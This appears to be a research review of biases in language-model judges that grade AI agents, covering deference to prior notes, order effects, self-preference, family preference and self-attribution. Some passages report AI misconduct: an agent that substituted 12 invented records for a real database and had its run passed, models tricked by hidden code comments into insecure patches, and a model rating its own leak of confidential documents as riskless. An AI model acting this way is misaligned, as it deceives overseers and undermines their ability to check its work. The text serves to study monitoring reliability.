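In another run, the agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but had created its own tables with 12 invented records. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, discovered the substitution and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When given a note that the work was complete, the judge saw the real tables listed but never queried them, and it gave the run 95.

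Three people examined 97 of the harmful reversals. By majority vote, they found that in 73% the judge had reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. In 18% it had searched less well, and in 9% it had invented evidence or a requirement.

More checking did not clearly protect judges from reversing correct verdicts. The two Claude judges were more likely to do so when they took more turns, while the other two were less likely. This doesn't show that extra checking caused the reversals, because the judges chose how long to investigate and may have looked longer when the evidence contradicted the note. Being able to run tests did not reliably help either, as Opus 4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B still reversed more than a third of their correct verdicts on SWE-bench Verified.

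The experiment shows that giving judges tools doesn't remove the bias. Tools may still reduce it, but all four judges had them, so there was no comparison with judges that only read a transcript.

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. Before any remedy, the note overturned 18% of the model's correct verdicts in this test, compared with 11% in the main results.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
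|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist that requires evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass that rejects unsupported fail verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The last column matters because the note also contradicted the judge's mistakes, and in those cases it was right. About a third of the corrections across the four judges came from better investigation. For example, one judge had accepted a claim about a blocked web page, but after reading the note it found an archived copy that showed the claim was false.

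Brown and colleagues caution that the most effective remedies also remove most of these corrections. The one-line warning still helps on balance, because the judge starts with more correct verdicts than wrong ones. If it judges 75 of 100 runs correctly, a note without the warning overturns about 14 correct verdicts and fixes about 8 wrong ones. With the warning, the note overturns about 4 and fixes 3. The researchers knew what kind of note the judge would receive when they wrote the warning, so it may work less well against other hints. Developers can also leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt, but the judge then loses the useful ones too.

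### Effects on scores and on rankings

A bias can distort scores without changing the ranking of agents. If a judge rates every agent 10 points too high, the ranking stays the same, but agents that deserve 70 will pass a threshold of 80. If the judge adds those points only to long answers, agents that write them also move up the ranking.

Order effects often do less damage to rankings than the flip rate suggests, according to Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength θ and estimates the probability that item i beats item j as

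P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

When two items are almost equally strong, each has close to a 50% chance of winning the comparison, so a flipped verdict has little effect on their estimated strengths. The effect is larger when their strengths are far apart, because the flipped verdict is then strong evidence in the wrong direction.

Brocai and Becker had six small language models compare pairs of texts from a set of 200 school texts, showing each pair in both orders, and checked the resulting rankings against teachers' ratings. Gemma 3 4B chose the same text in both orders only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet the two models' rankings matched the teachers' ratings almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. GPT-5.4 mini was about as consistent as nano, at 80%, but its ranking matched the teachers' ratings clearly better, with a correlation of 0.83.

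Across these texts and a set of student essays, consistency on the pairs furthest apart predicted ranking accuracy well (a correlation of 0.90), while consistency on the closest pairs predicted it poorly (0.25). These correlations are based on only 12 combinations of judge and text set.

Length preferences can also leave a ranking of models mostly intact if they do not favour particular models. In *AudioJudge* (2025), judges of spoken answers preferred longer ones, but mainly when the answers were close in quality, and the correlation for the model ranking stayed above 0.9.

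A false note could change the rankings, depending on which runs carry it. If every run carried the same note, pass rates would fall for all agents and their order might stay the same. But an earlier screening would normally flag only some runs, and an agent whose runs it flagged by mistake could drop below an equally good competitor.

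## Experiments on whether judges favour their own text

A judge can also distort a ranking through self-preference, the tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. Developers often use the same few models to produce answers and to grade them. In Cao and colleagues' audit, for example, GPT-5 graded its own runs. Researchers have measured self-preference mostly on single answers, and they disagree about how large it is.

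Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) claimed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that language models favour their own text, and later studies set out to test this. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from two datasets. Each model compared its own summaries with those of the other two models and of human writers, and tended to choose its own. The models' preferences also contradicted one another. For example, if GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 55% of the time, at least one of them is overrating its own work, because the two figures add up to more than 100%.

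The models could also recognise their own summaries to some extent. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model was at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference, but they cautioned that the correlation doesn't prove it. The weaker judges' choices also depended heavily on the order of the summaries. Llama 2 reversed its choice on 89% of pairs when the two summaries were swapped, compared with 25% for GPT-4.

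### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time. A panel of three other models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by the panel's standard Qwen slightly underrated itself. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it picked the same winner as human annotators 74% of the time in a test on 100 pairs of answers.

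Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split a judge's bias into two parts:

bias = (1 − w) × u − w × (1 − r)

Here w is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, u is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and r is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is better. The first term covers comparisons where the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and the second covers those where it wrongly rejects it.

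Suppose a judge compares 100 of its answers with a rival's, and its answer is better in 60 cases and worse in 40. It picks its own answer in 51 of the 60 and in 18 of the 40. It therefore picks its own answer 69 times, although that answer is better only 60 times, which is a bias of 9 percentage points. The formula gives the same result: 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09.

A second judge might pick its own answer in 42 of the 60 cases where that answer deserved to win, and in 18 of the 40 where it didn't. It votes for itself 60 times in total, which matches the 60 wins it deserved, so its net bias is zero despite the 18 unearned votes. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on u, the rate of unearned votes.

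### Replacing one wrong answer with another

Even when a judge votes for its own answer undeservedly, the reason may not be that it wrote the answer. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell that its solution is wrong. If it chooses at random on such problems, it will pick its own wrong answer half the time, and will pick another model's wrong answer just as often.

Roytburg and colleagues control for this by changing only the author. They take the questions on which the judge's answer lost to a reference answer, and replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to that reference. Then they measure

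excess = P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks the other model's losing answer)

on the same question and against the same reference. The judge sees each pair in both orders. If several other models also failed the question, their results are averaged into one figure.

In the example, the first judge picked its own worse answer in 18 of 40 cases, or 45%. If it also picks the substitute in 16 of the 40, or 40%, the difference is only 5 percentage points, and authorship would account for just 2 of the 18 wrong votes.

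The team reran four earlier studies this way, using 16 models and nine datasets. The studies covered Panickssery and colleagues' news summaries, Chen and colleagues' open-ended tasks, mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions, and a reading test. The table shows a few of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset. The fourth column is calculated from the other two figures.

| Dataset | Judge | Picks its own worse answer | Picks another model's worse answer | Excess (points) |
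|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| MBPP-Plus (coding) | Qwen2.5 32B | 15.3% | 14.8% | +0.5 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | +2.8 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
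| XSum (news summaries) | GPT-4 | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The paper's headline figure of 89.6% is the share of the bias that the control removes, leaving 10.4%. It is the average relative reduction over the 50 combinations other than news summaries. The introduction is consistent with this, attributing the 89.6% to the judges' uncertainty, but the abstract reads as though that share survived the control.

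That average weights each combination equally and includes reductions of more than 100%, where the judge picked its own bad answers less often than other models' bad answers. Capping these at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. Either way, most of the unearned votes in these studies were ordinary errors on hard items.

The remaining bias was statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations, where the excess ranged from 1 to 23 points and averaged about 10. It would be a real problem for a developer using Llama 3.3 70B to grade multiple-choice answers, whatever the overall average.

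The control also reverses Chen and colleagues' finding that small models favour their own answers most. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B chose its own answers 41.7 points more often than the panel did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14B version. But the 0.5B model picked its own losing answers 49.8% of the time and other models' losing answers just as often, which is consistent with random choice. If the panel preferred its answers in only 8% of comparisons, random choice alone would produce a gap of 42 points. With the control, the 0.5B model showed no excess preference for its own answers, while the 14B model showed an excess of 9.2 points and the 32B model 11.9.

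The method matches answers only by whether they lost, so the substitute may still be better than the judge's own answer. This weakness matters most for the news summaries, where the substitutes for GPT-4's work came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. The large negative result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 disfavours its own writing, although it undermines the original evidence that GPT-4 favours it.

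### Bias in both directions

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used answers of roughly equal quality instead of wrong ones. Two models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave answers to 100 questions scores out of 10, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25. Twenty other models then compared their own answers with the ones they were paired with. A choice counted only if the model made it with the two answers shown in either order. The baseline was how often the same judge chose a given answer when two other models had written the pair.

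Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a self-preference of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, a self-preference of −23 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Seven of the twenty missed the better answer in more than a fifth of the pairs where one was clearly better, so their self-preference figures are hard to interpret.

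The baseline doesn't control for cases where the judge prefers a style that it also happens to write in. A model that writes in bullet points and scores them highly would appear to favour itself, even if it scored another model's bullet points just as highly.

### Judging content without a style

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) avoided the problem of style by having models select text rather than write it. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each received the same 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as a description of a character or an event, and chose the 20 they considered most useful. Each model did this 30 times. The choices still differed by model, and in 50.7% of cases a simple program could identify which of the ten had made a selection.

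The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, depth, coherence and how well they would work as a story, without knowing which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

Chae and colleagues used a statistical model to account for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. They also dropped two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost every selection one of two adjacent scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.06.

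With those two judges included, the figure was 0.18 points and statistically significant, so the result depends on whether they are excluded. In a second analysis, which kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, self-preference was not significant on average but varied considerably from judge to judge. As in Yang and colleagues' study, an average near zero can hide some judges that favour themselves and others that do the opposite.

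### The effect of a label

Chae and colleagues then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. For each judge, they chose 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, to which the judge had given similar scores when it didn't know the source. The prompt described a selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". These are the average scores:

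| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved the score by about 0.43 points, and the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised scores under "own" and lowered them under "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under "own", while GPT-5.5 only lowered them under "other".

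In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that on one of their two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled with their own name, even when the labels were swapped. They found no clear effect on the other dataset or for Llama 2.

A smaller test on 90 research proposals suggests that the effect extends beyond story ingredients, although it was weaker and less uniform. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale and its novelty score by slightly more, but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.1. Nobody knew the true quality of the work in either test, so the experiment shows that labels change scores but not which label makes them more accurate.

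### Criteria that a program can check

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests whether judges still favour their own text when they decide yes or no whether a response meets specific criteria. Vague questions such as "which answer is better?" leave room for taste. In two of the paper's three benchmarks, a program can check whether each criterion is met. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with tests that the code must pass. The judge has to decide without running that program.

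Twelve models served as both writers and judges. Among the criteria that an answer had failed, Pombal and colleagues counted how often the judge wrongly passed them, then calculated

ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own answers / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own code failed, or 38%. For unrelated models' code, the average was 1.9%, which gives a ratio of about 20. Yet GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a more typical ratio of 1.8, with rates of 30% for its own code and 17% for unrelated models' code.

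Eight of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1 on LiveCodeBench, but only two did on IFEval. Judges probably make fewer errors when checking for commas than when predicting whether a program will pass a test.

A strong programmer's failures may be subtler and so harder to spot, which could explain part of GPT-5's ratio. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio fell to between 5.5 (against Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 12.3 (against Qwen3 235B), so difficulty explains only part of the gap. These ratios are very uncertain, because each comparison used fewer than 250 tests and several tests can belong to the same faulty program. The study's margins of error are probably too narrow, because they treat those tests as independent.

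A repeated misreading could also explain the result, without any favouritism. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the code, it may misread it in the same way when it judges the code. Another model's code could fail the same test for a different reason, which GPT-5 would spot more easily.

In one check on mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions, Roytburg and colleagues used only substitute answers that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge's. A shared misunderstanding should make both answers equally attractive to the judge. For eight of eleven judges, the excess of votes for their own answers was zero or negative. It was still 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5 32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5 72B, so something about these models' own answers other than the conclusion seems to attract their votes. The check did not include GPT-5 as a judge.

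On the third benchmark, HealthBench, judges assess medical advice against criteria written by people. No program can supply the correct verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models as the reference. After adjustment for general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high. Margins like these can change the ranking of closely matched models. However, the Llama 4 and Claude judges wrongly passed their own answers less often than unrelated models' answers.

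### Length, familiarity and recognition

Pombal and colleagues also looked for what drives the bias by recalculating the ratio for answers of similar length, answers similarly familiar to the judge, and answers that the judge did or did not recognise as its own. A familiar answer is one with low perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. The length figures cover all twelve judges. The others cover only the nine with openly available weights, so they exclude GPT-5.

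| Answers compared | IFEval | HealthBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Longest quarter | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |
| Most familiar quarter | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Recognised as the judge's own | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Not recognised | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Length clearly matters for code, perhaps because long programs are harder to check, but it makes little difference on IFEval. Self-preference persisted on LiveCodeBench even when all the answers were equally familiar, so familiarity is probably not the whole cause. On the other two benchmarks, little self-preference remained.

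The LiveCodeBench results differ most clearly by whether the judge recognised the code as its own. Judges were too lenient towards code they recognised and slightly too strict with the rest. This supports Panickssery and colleagues' original suspicion, but recognition was not randomly assigned, so a feature such as a distinctive way of commenting code could make an answer both easier to recognise and more appealing.

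Chae and colleagues' results are also compatible with this account. A list of story ingredients may contain too few clues for a judge to recognise its own work, and a label supplies the missing information. They describe this as speculation because their experiment didn't test whether the judges could recognise their own selections.

### What hiding the author can fix

The simplest precaution is to remove any label that identifies the author of the work being judged, and the label experiment gives a good reason to do so. This is harder when a model reviews its own draft in the same conversation. That situation can also produce self-attribution bias, in which a model rates an action more leniently when the action is presented as its own.

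The style of a text can still identify its author after the labels are removed. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, which reduced base Llama 3.1 8B's excess self-votes from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But their measure counts errors on hard items as self-preference, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from disguising the author.

The reading test that Roytburg and colleagues reran came from a study by Mahbub and Feng, who had tried to reduce self-preference by replacing words with synonyms and paraphrasing answers. With the control, only one of the three judges, Llama 4 Scout, picked its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, by 6.5 points. The other two picked their own less often, by 6.5 and 7.6 points, so they had no self-preference for the rewording to reduce.

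Asking the judge to reason for longer does not reliably reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that written reasoning before the verdict reduced excess self-preference for some judges and increased it for others, and Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on IFEval when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used more reasoning. Yang and colleagues instead made four strongly biased judges choose a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, and by 70% for LongCat-Flash-Chat.

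Using several judges reduces the effect of one model's bias. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of five models from different developers lowered the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to about 4. Some bias remains, partly because the judges make some of the same mistakes.

None of these disguises helps with the largest source of unearned votes, which is the judge's inability to tell a wrong answer from a right one. Such a judge would accept another model's wrong answer almost as readily as its own. For questions the judge can't grade correctly, the developer needs a more capable judge or a check that doesn't depend on the judge recognising the right answer, such as running the code.

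## Self-preference measured on agent runs

An agent's run contains tool results that a judge can check, which should leave less room for favouritism than a single answer does. But a run also contains far more text in the agent's own style, which could make its author easier to recognise. Developers often grade an agent with another model from the same company, so several studies of agent runs look for same-family preference, a judge's tendency to favour models from its own developer.

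### The same coding runs under two judges

*AgentLens*, a benchmark by Podivilov and colleagues at Explyt, which makes a coding assistant, has 16 programming scenarios. The team took them from interviews with programmers about their recent work and from anonymised summaries of how customers use the product. A language model plays the user twice in each scenario, once as a relaxed person who rarely helps and once as a mildly rude one, so each agent completes 32 runs. Programs check what can be tested automatically, such as whether the tests pass and whether the agent left other files alone. A judge then scores each run on its end result, instruction compliance, pitfalls (such as loops or stopping too early), pleasantness and tool use. Explyt runs the benchmark every night to catch regressions in its own agent.

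To compare two agents, a judge reads both runs and an earlier written review of each, then decides which agent did better on one metric. Podivilov and colleagues tested for order effects by swapping the agents. If s(A,B) is the average advantage of the agent shown second when A comes first, then

effect = (s(A,B) − s(B,A)) / 2

order residual = (s(A,B) + s(B,A)) / 2

For pleasantness, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an advantage of −0.50 when Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and Opus had an advantage of +0.52 when Haiku came first. The effect is therefore −0.51, in favour of Opus, with a residual of 0.01. In ten such checks, no residual was larger than 0.04.

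These are averages, so individual verdicts could still flip in opposite directions and cancel out. The judge also relies mainly on the written reviews, which are the same in both orders. This probably makes the verdict more stable, but swapping the order would not reveal a mistake in a review, because the mistake would affect both orders equally.

In the self-preference test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same set of runs, produced by agents using those two models. The judges picked different winners in 36 of 157 comparisons (23%).

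| Metric | Each judge favoured its own family | Each judge favoured the other family |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 11 | 0 |
| End result | 7 | 3 |
| Tool use | 7 | 2 |
| Instruction compliance | 3 | 2 |
| Pitfalls | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 29 (18%) | 7 (5%) |

There were 22 more disagreements in the self-favouring direction than in the other, whereas without any family preference the two should be about equally common. Pleasantness, the most subjective metric, accounts for half of the excess.

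The 157 comparisons are not independent, because the five metrics describe the same pairs of runs, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than 157 separate comparisons would be. The test also can't show which judge is biased. If GPT-5.5 were neutral and Sonnet strongly favoured its own runs, the table could look the same. Changing the judge moved the scores by about 4% of the full range on average, and both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent overall.

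### A difference of differences

In a larger study of customer-service runs, *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), language-model judges scored about 3,700 tau2-bench conversations on a seven-point scale. The conversations came from 25 agents using models from six developers. The study counted the same model at two randomness settings as two agents.

GPT-5.5 gave scores about 0.8 points lower overall than Claude Opus 4.8 did, so a higher score from Opus for a Claude agent is not by itself proof of self-preference. The team at Amazon therefore compared the gap between the two judges' scores for Claude agents with the gap for all other agents. This table uses invented averages to illustrate the calculation.

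| Agents | Opus 4.8 as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 5.00 | 3.60 | 1.40 |
| All others | 3.80 | 3.15 | 0.65 |

Bodhwani and colleagues found that the difference between the gaps is 1.40 − 0.65 = 0.75. If GPT-5.5 were equally strict with everyone, the difference would be zero. A second pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, gave a similar result of 0.67.

Bodhwani's team attributes the 0.75 points to the Claude judge favouring its own family. GPT-5.5 might instead be scoring Claude agents too low, or scoring OpenAI's agents, which are among the "others", too high.

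The calculation also removes only a constant difference in strictness between the judges. Suppose GPT-5.5 gave every agent 80% of the score that Opus gave. A strong agent would get 5 from Opus and 4 from GPT-5.5, while a weak one would get 2.5 and 2. The gap between the judges would be half a point larger for the strong agent, even without favouritism. The Claude agents completed 78% of their tasks on average, compared with 34% for Meta's and 40% for Mistral's, so this effect could account for part of the result.

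The six Claude agents had an average rank of 5.5 out of 25 by the benchmark's own check of whether each task succeeded. Both judges ranked them lower on average: Opus, a Claude model, at 7.7 and GPT-5.5 at 10.5. Opus also gave the top three places to OpenAI's agents. The judges were scoring quality of service as well as success, so these differences are not necessarily errors, but they make it hard to attribute the 0.75 points simply to Opus inflating Claude agents' scores.

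The two judges' rankings of all 25 agents had a correlation of 0.92, so the family preference left the broad order intact. But one version of Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fourth with the Claude judge and ninth with GPT-5.5. One version of Qwen3-235B, which belongs to neither family, moved even further, from twelfth to fourth. The judges evidently have other preferences that affect rankings at least as much as family does.

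### Small effects and null results

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that respond to simulated customers' complaints. The agents talk to the customer but don't use tools. Judges score each conversation from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how it handled the process, and how fair the remedy was.

To measure self-preference, the researchers standardised each judge's scores by subtracting that judge's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then compared each score with the average of the other three judges' scores for the same conversation. All four judges favoured the agent that used their own model. The advantage was 0.09 standard deviations for GPT-5, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B and 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek's advantage equals roughly 0.12 points on the five-point scale.

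Ng and colleagues describe this as a preference for the judge's own model family, but their figures support only a preference for the judge's own model. GPT-5 was the only judge with other models from its family among the agents. It showed no significant preference for GPT-4o (0.03) and marked GPT-4o mini down (−0.12).

The preferences hardly changed the rankings. All four judges put GPT-5 first, DeepSeek second, Qwen third and GPT-4o fourth, and disagreed only about whether Llama or Gemini 2.5 Flash came fifth. DeepSeek's preference for itself did not move it past GPT-5, partly because DeepSeek also overrated GPT-5 by almost as much (0.13). The top two agents were very close anyway, and in the benchmark's main results GPT-5 as judge put DeepSeek slightly ahead, 3.65 to 3.58.

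*Counsel* found no significant same-family preference. Its GPT-OSS and Qwen judges evaluated customer-service runs by agents from both families, and none flagged a significantly smaller share of steps for agents from its own family.

That test doesn't account for how many mistakes each agent made, but the human reviews allow a rough correction. These are the faults each judge found and people confirmed, including those the judge explained badly.

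| Judge | In GPT-OSS-20B's runs | In Qwen3-235B's runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 195 | 119 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 130 | 115 |
| Qwen3-235B | 105 | 77 |

If Qwen3 were lenient towards its own runs, it should have found relatively few faults in them. It found 65% as many faults in its own runs as GPT-OSS at high reasoning did, and 54% as many in the other agent's runs, which is the opposite of favouritism. Compared with GPT-OSS at low reasoning, the figures are 67% and 81%, which would fit favouritism. Since the direction changes with the GPT-OSS reasoning setting, these counts are not a good reason to doubt the null result.

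### When a person's work is better

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

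This result is more troubling than a disagreement between two judges, because Epoch had a standard by which the human work was better. It also shows that the problem persists in some of the strongest models of late 2026. But only a test like the control for wrong answers would show whether the models favour their own work or fail to recognise good research.

### Panels of judges

A developer might try to cancel out these preferences by using judges from several families. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a panel's verdicts depend on which judges are in it. They used single answers, not agent runs, and older open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. A judge from each family compared answers from all four, in both orders, on 194 prompts. No judge evaluated its own answers.

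Awuni and colleagues measure family preference by keeping the answers the same and comparing how much different judges support each family. A judge's support for a family is the average share of comparisons that the family wins, with a tie counting as half. Comparing one judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would make a judge from the strongest family look biased even if it were fair.

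| | Qwen answers | Yi answers |
|---|---|---|
| Support from their own family's judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| That judge's average support for the other families | 0.460 | 0.501 |
| Other judges' average support for these answers | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| Obvious measure (first row minus second) | +0.160 | −0.004 |
| Corrected measure (first row minus third) | +0.076 | +0.076 |

Qwen's and Yi's judges each gave their own family's answers 7.6 percentage points more support than the other judges did, although the obvious measure makes Qwen's judge look strongly biased and Yi's neutral. By the same comparison, the preference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Accounting for which answer people considered better did not reduce the preference, but two annotators agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs they labelled.

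The team then compared the verdicts of different panels with those of a balanced panel of all four judges. When one judge on the panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from the balanced panel's. Family preference does not explain all of these differences, since removing a family from the balanced panel also changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4% of pairs.

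A balanced panel prevents one family's judge from having undue influence, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the judges share. On the customer-service runs, Bodhwani's team compared the judges' verdicts with success rates for 87 pairs of agents that differed by less than ten percentage points. The best single judge preferred the less successful agent in 27 pairs, or 31%. The average of four judges, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, was also wrong on 27 pairs.

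### Reviewing one's own action

An agent can also judge its own work. A coding agent might write a patch and then, in the same conversation, decide whether it is safe to merge. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that this makes models more lenient. Their test keeps the action the same, unlike a comparison between two agents' runs, so a difference in style or quality can't explain the result.

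The researchers, from Anthropic and the MATS research programme, presented actions in three ways. In a fresh context, the user's message contains the action, with no sign of who produced it, and asks for a rating. In the previous-turn format, the action appears in the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks about it. In the same-turn format, the model acts and rates the action in a single reply.

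One experiment used SWE-bench problems that a weaker model had failed to solve. GPT-5 wrote patches and rated how likely they were to be correct, and the benchmark's tests determined which ones worked. The table gives the AUROC of GPT-5's ratings for telling working patches from broken ones.

| Presentation | GPT-5 rates its own patches | Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | – |
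| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

When GPT-5 rated patches in a fresh context, it scored a broken patch above a working one about 1 time in 100. When it rated its patch in the same reply as the patch itself, this happened about 11 times in 100, mainly because its ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones.

In the right-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 remained accurate when GPT-5's patches were presented as if Claude had written them. A developer who tested a reviewer only on other models' patches could therefore easily miss the problem, because the results would be excellent until the reviewer judged its own work. The finding also suggests that the model somehow recognises its own actions, because the format alone did not lower accuracy.

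Khullar and colleagues tested ten models on coding and tool-use tasks. All ten showed the bias, though not every model showed it on every task. In one test, comments hidden in a project's code had tricked the models into writing insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

In a simulated company mailbox, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

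Telling the model who wrote a patch had little effect. In a fresh context, a model's average risk score usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, to another model or to nobody. This may still be compatible with the label experiment on story ingredients, where the words "your own selection" raised scores by about 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, because half a point out of ten is a similar fraction of the scale. Khullar's team considered such a shift small because the conversation formats caused much larger ones. The story selections also had no correct answer, which gives a label more room to influence the score.

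Having Claude Sonnet 4 reason more when it rated the risk of code did not consistently reduce its self-preference.

The experiments used short, simple conversations, so the size of the effect in a run with hundreds of steps is unknown. A long run contains more of the agent's earlier commitments, which could strengthen the bias, but many agents also summarise or drop old messages to save space, which could weaken it. Moving the action to a fresh context avoids the bias in either case, but takes more computation because the reviewer can't reuse what the agent has already computed for the conversation.

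### When the bias matters

When two agents' success rates are far apart, a small preference for one family will rarely change the winner. On the customer-service runs, the Opus judge preferred the less successful agent in only 2 of the 211 pairs whose success rates differed by at least ten percentage points. A small bias can decide the result in closer pairs, where the judge's error rate was 31%, although not all of those errors are due to family preference and the success rates are themselves uncertain. Bodhwani's team roughly halved the error rate, to 14.8%, by not ranking a pair when the gap in scores was within random variation, but this left more than half of the close pairs unranked.

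The coding leaderboard by Podivilov and colleagues includes a close pair of this kind. With Explyt's own agent software, GPT-5.5 scored 73.0 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.2. The judge was GPT-5.4, from the same family as GPT-5.5. Sonnet passed the programmed checks on 81.2% of runs and GPT-5.5 on 75.0%, so GPT-5.5's lead came entirely from the judge's scores. A relative shift of about 3.4 points in the average of the five judged metrics would erase that lead. A Claude model, Opus 4.7, still led the table with 81.5.

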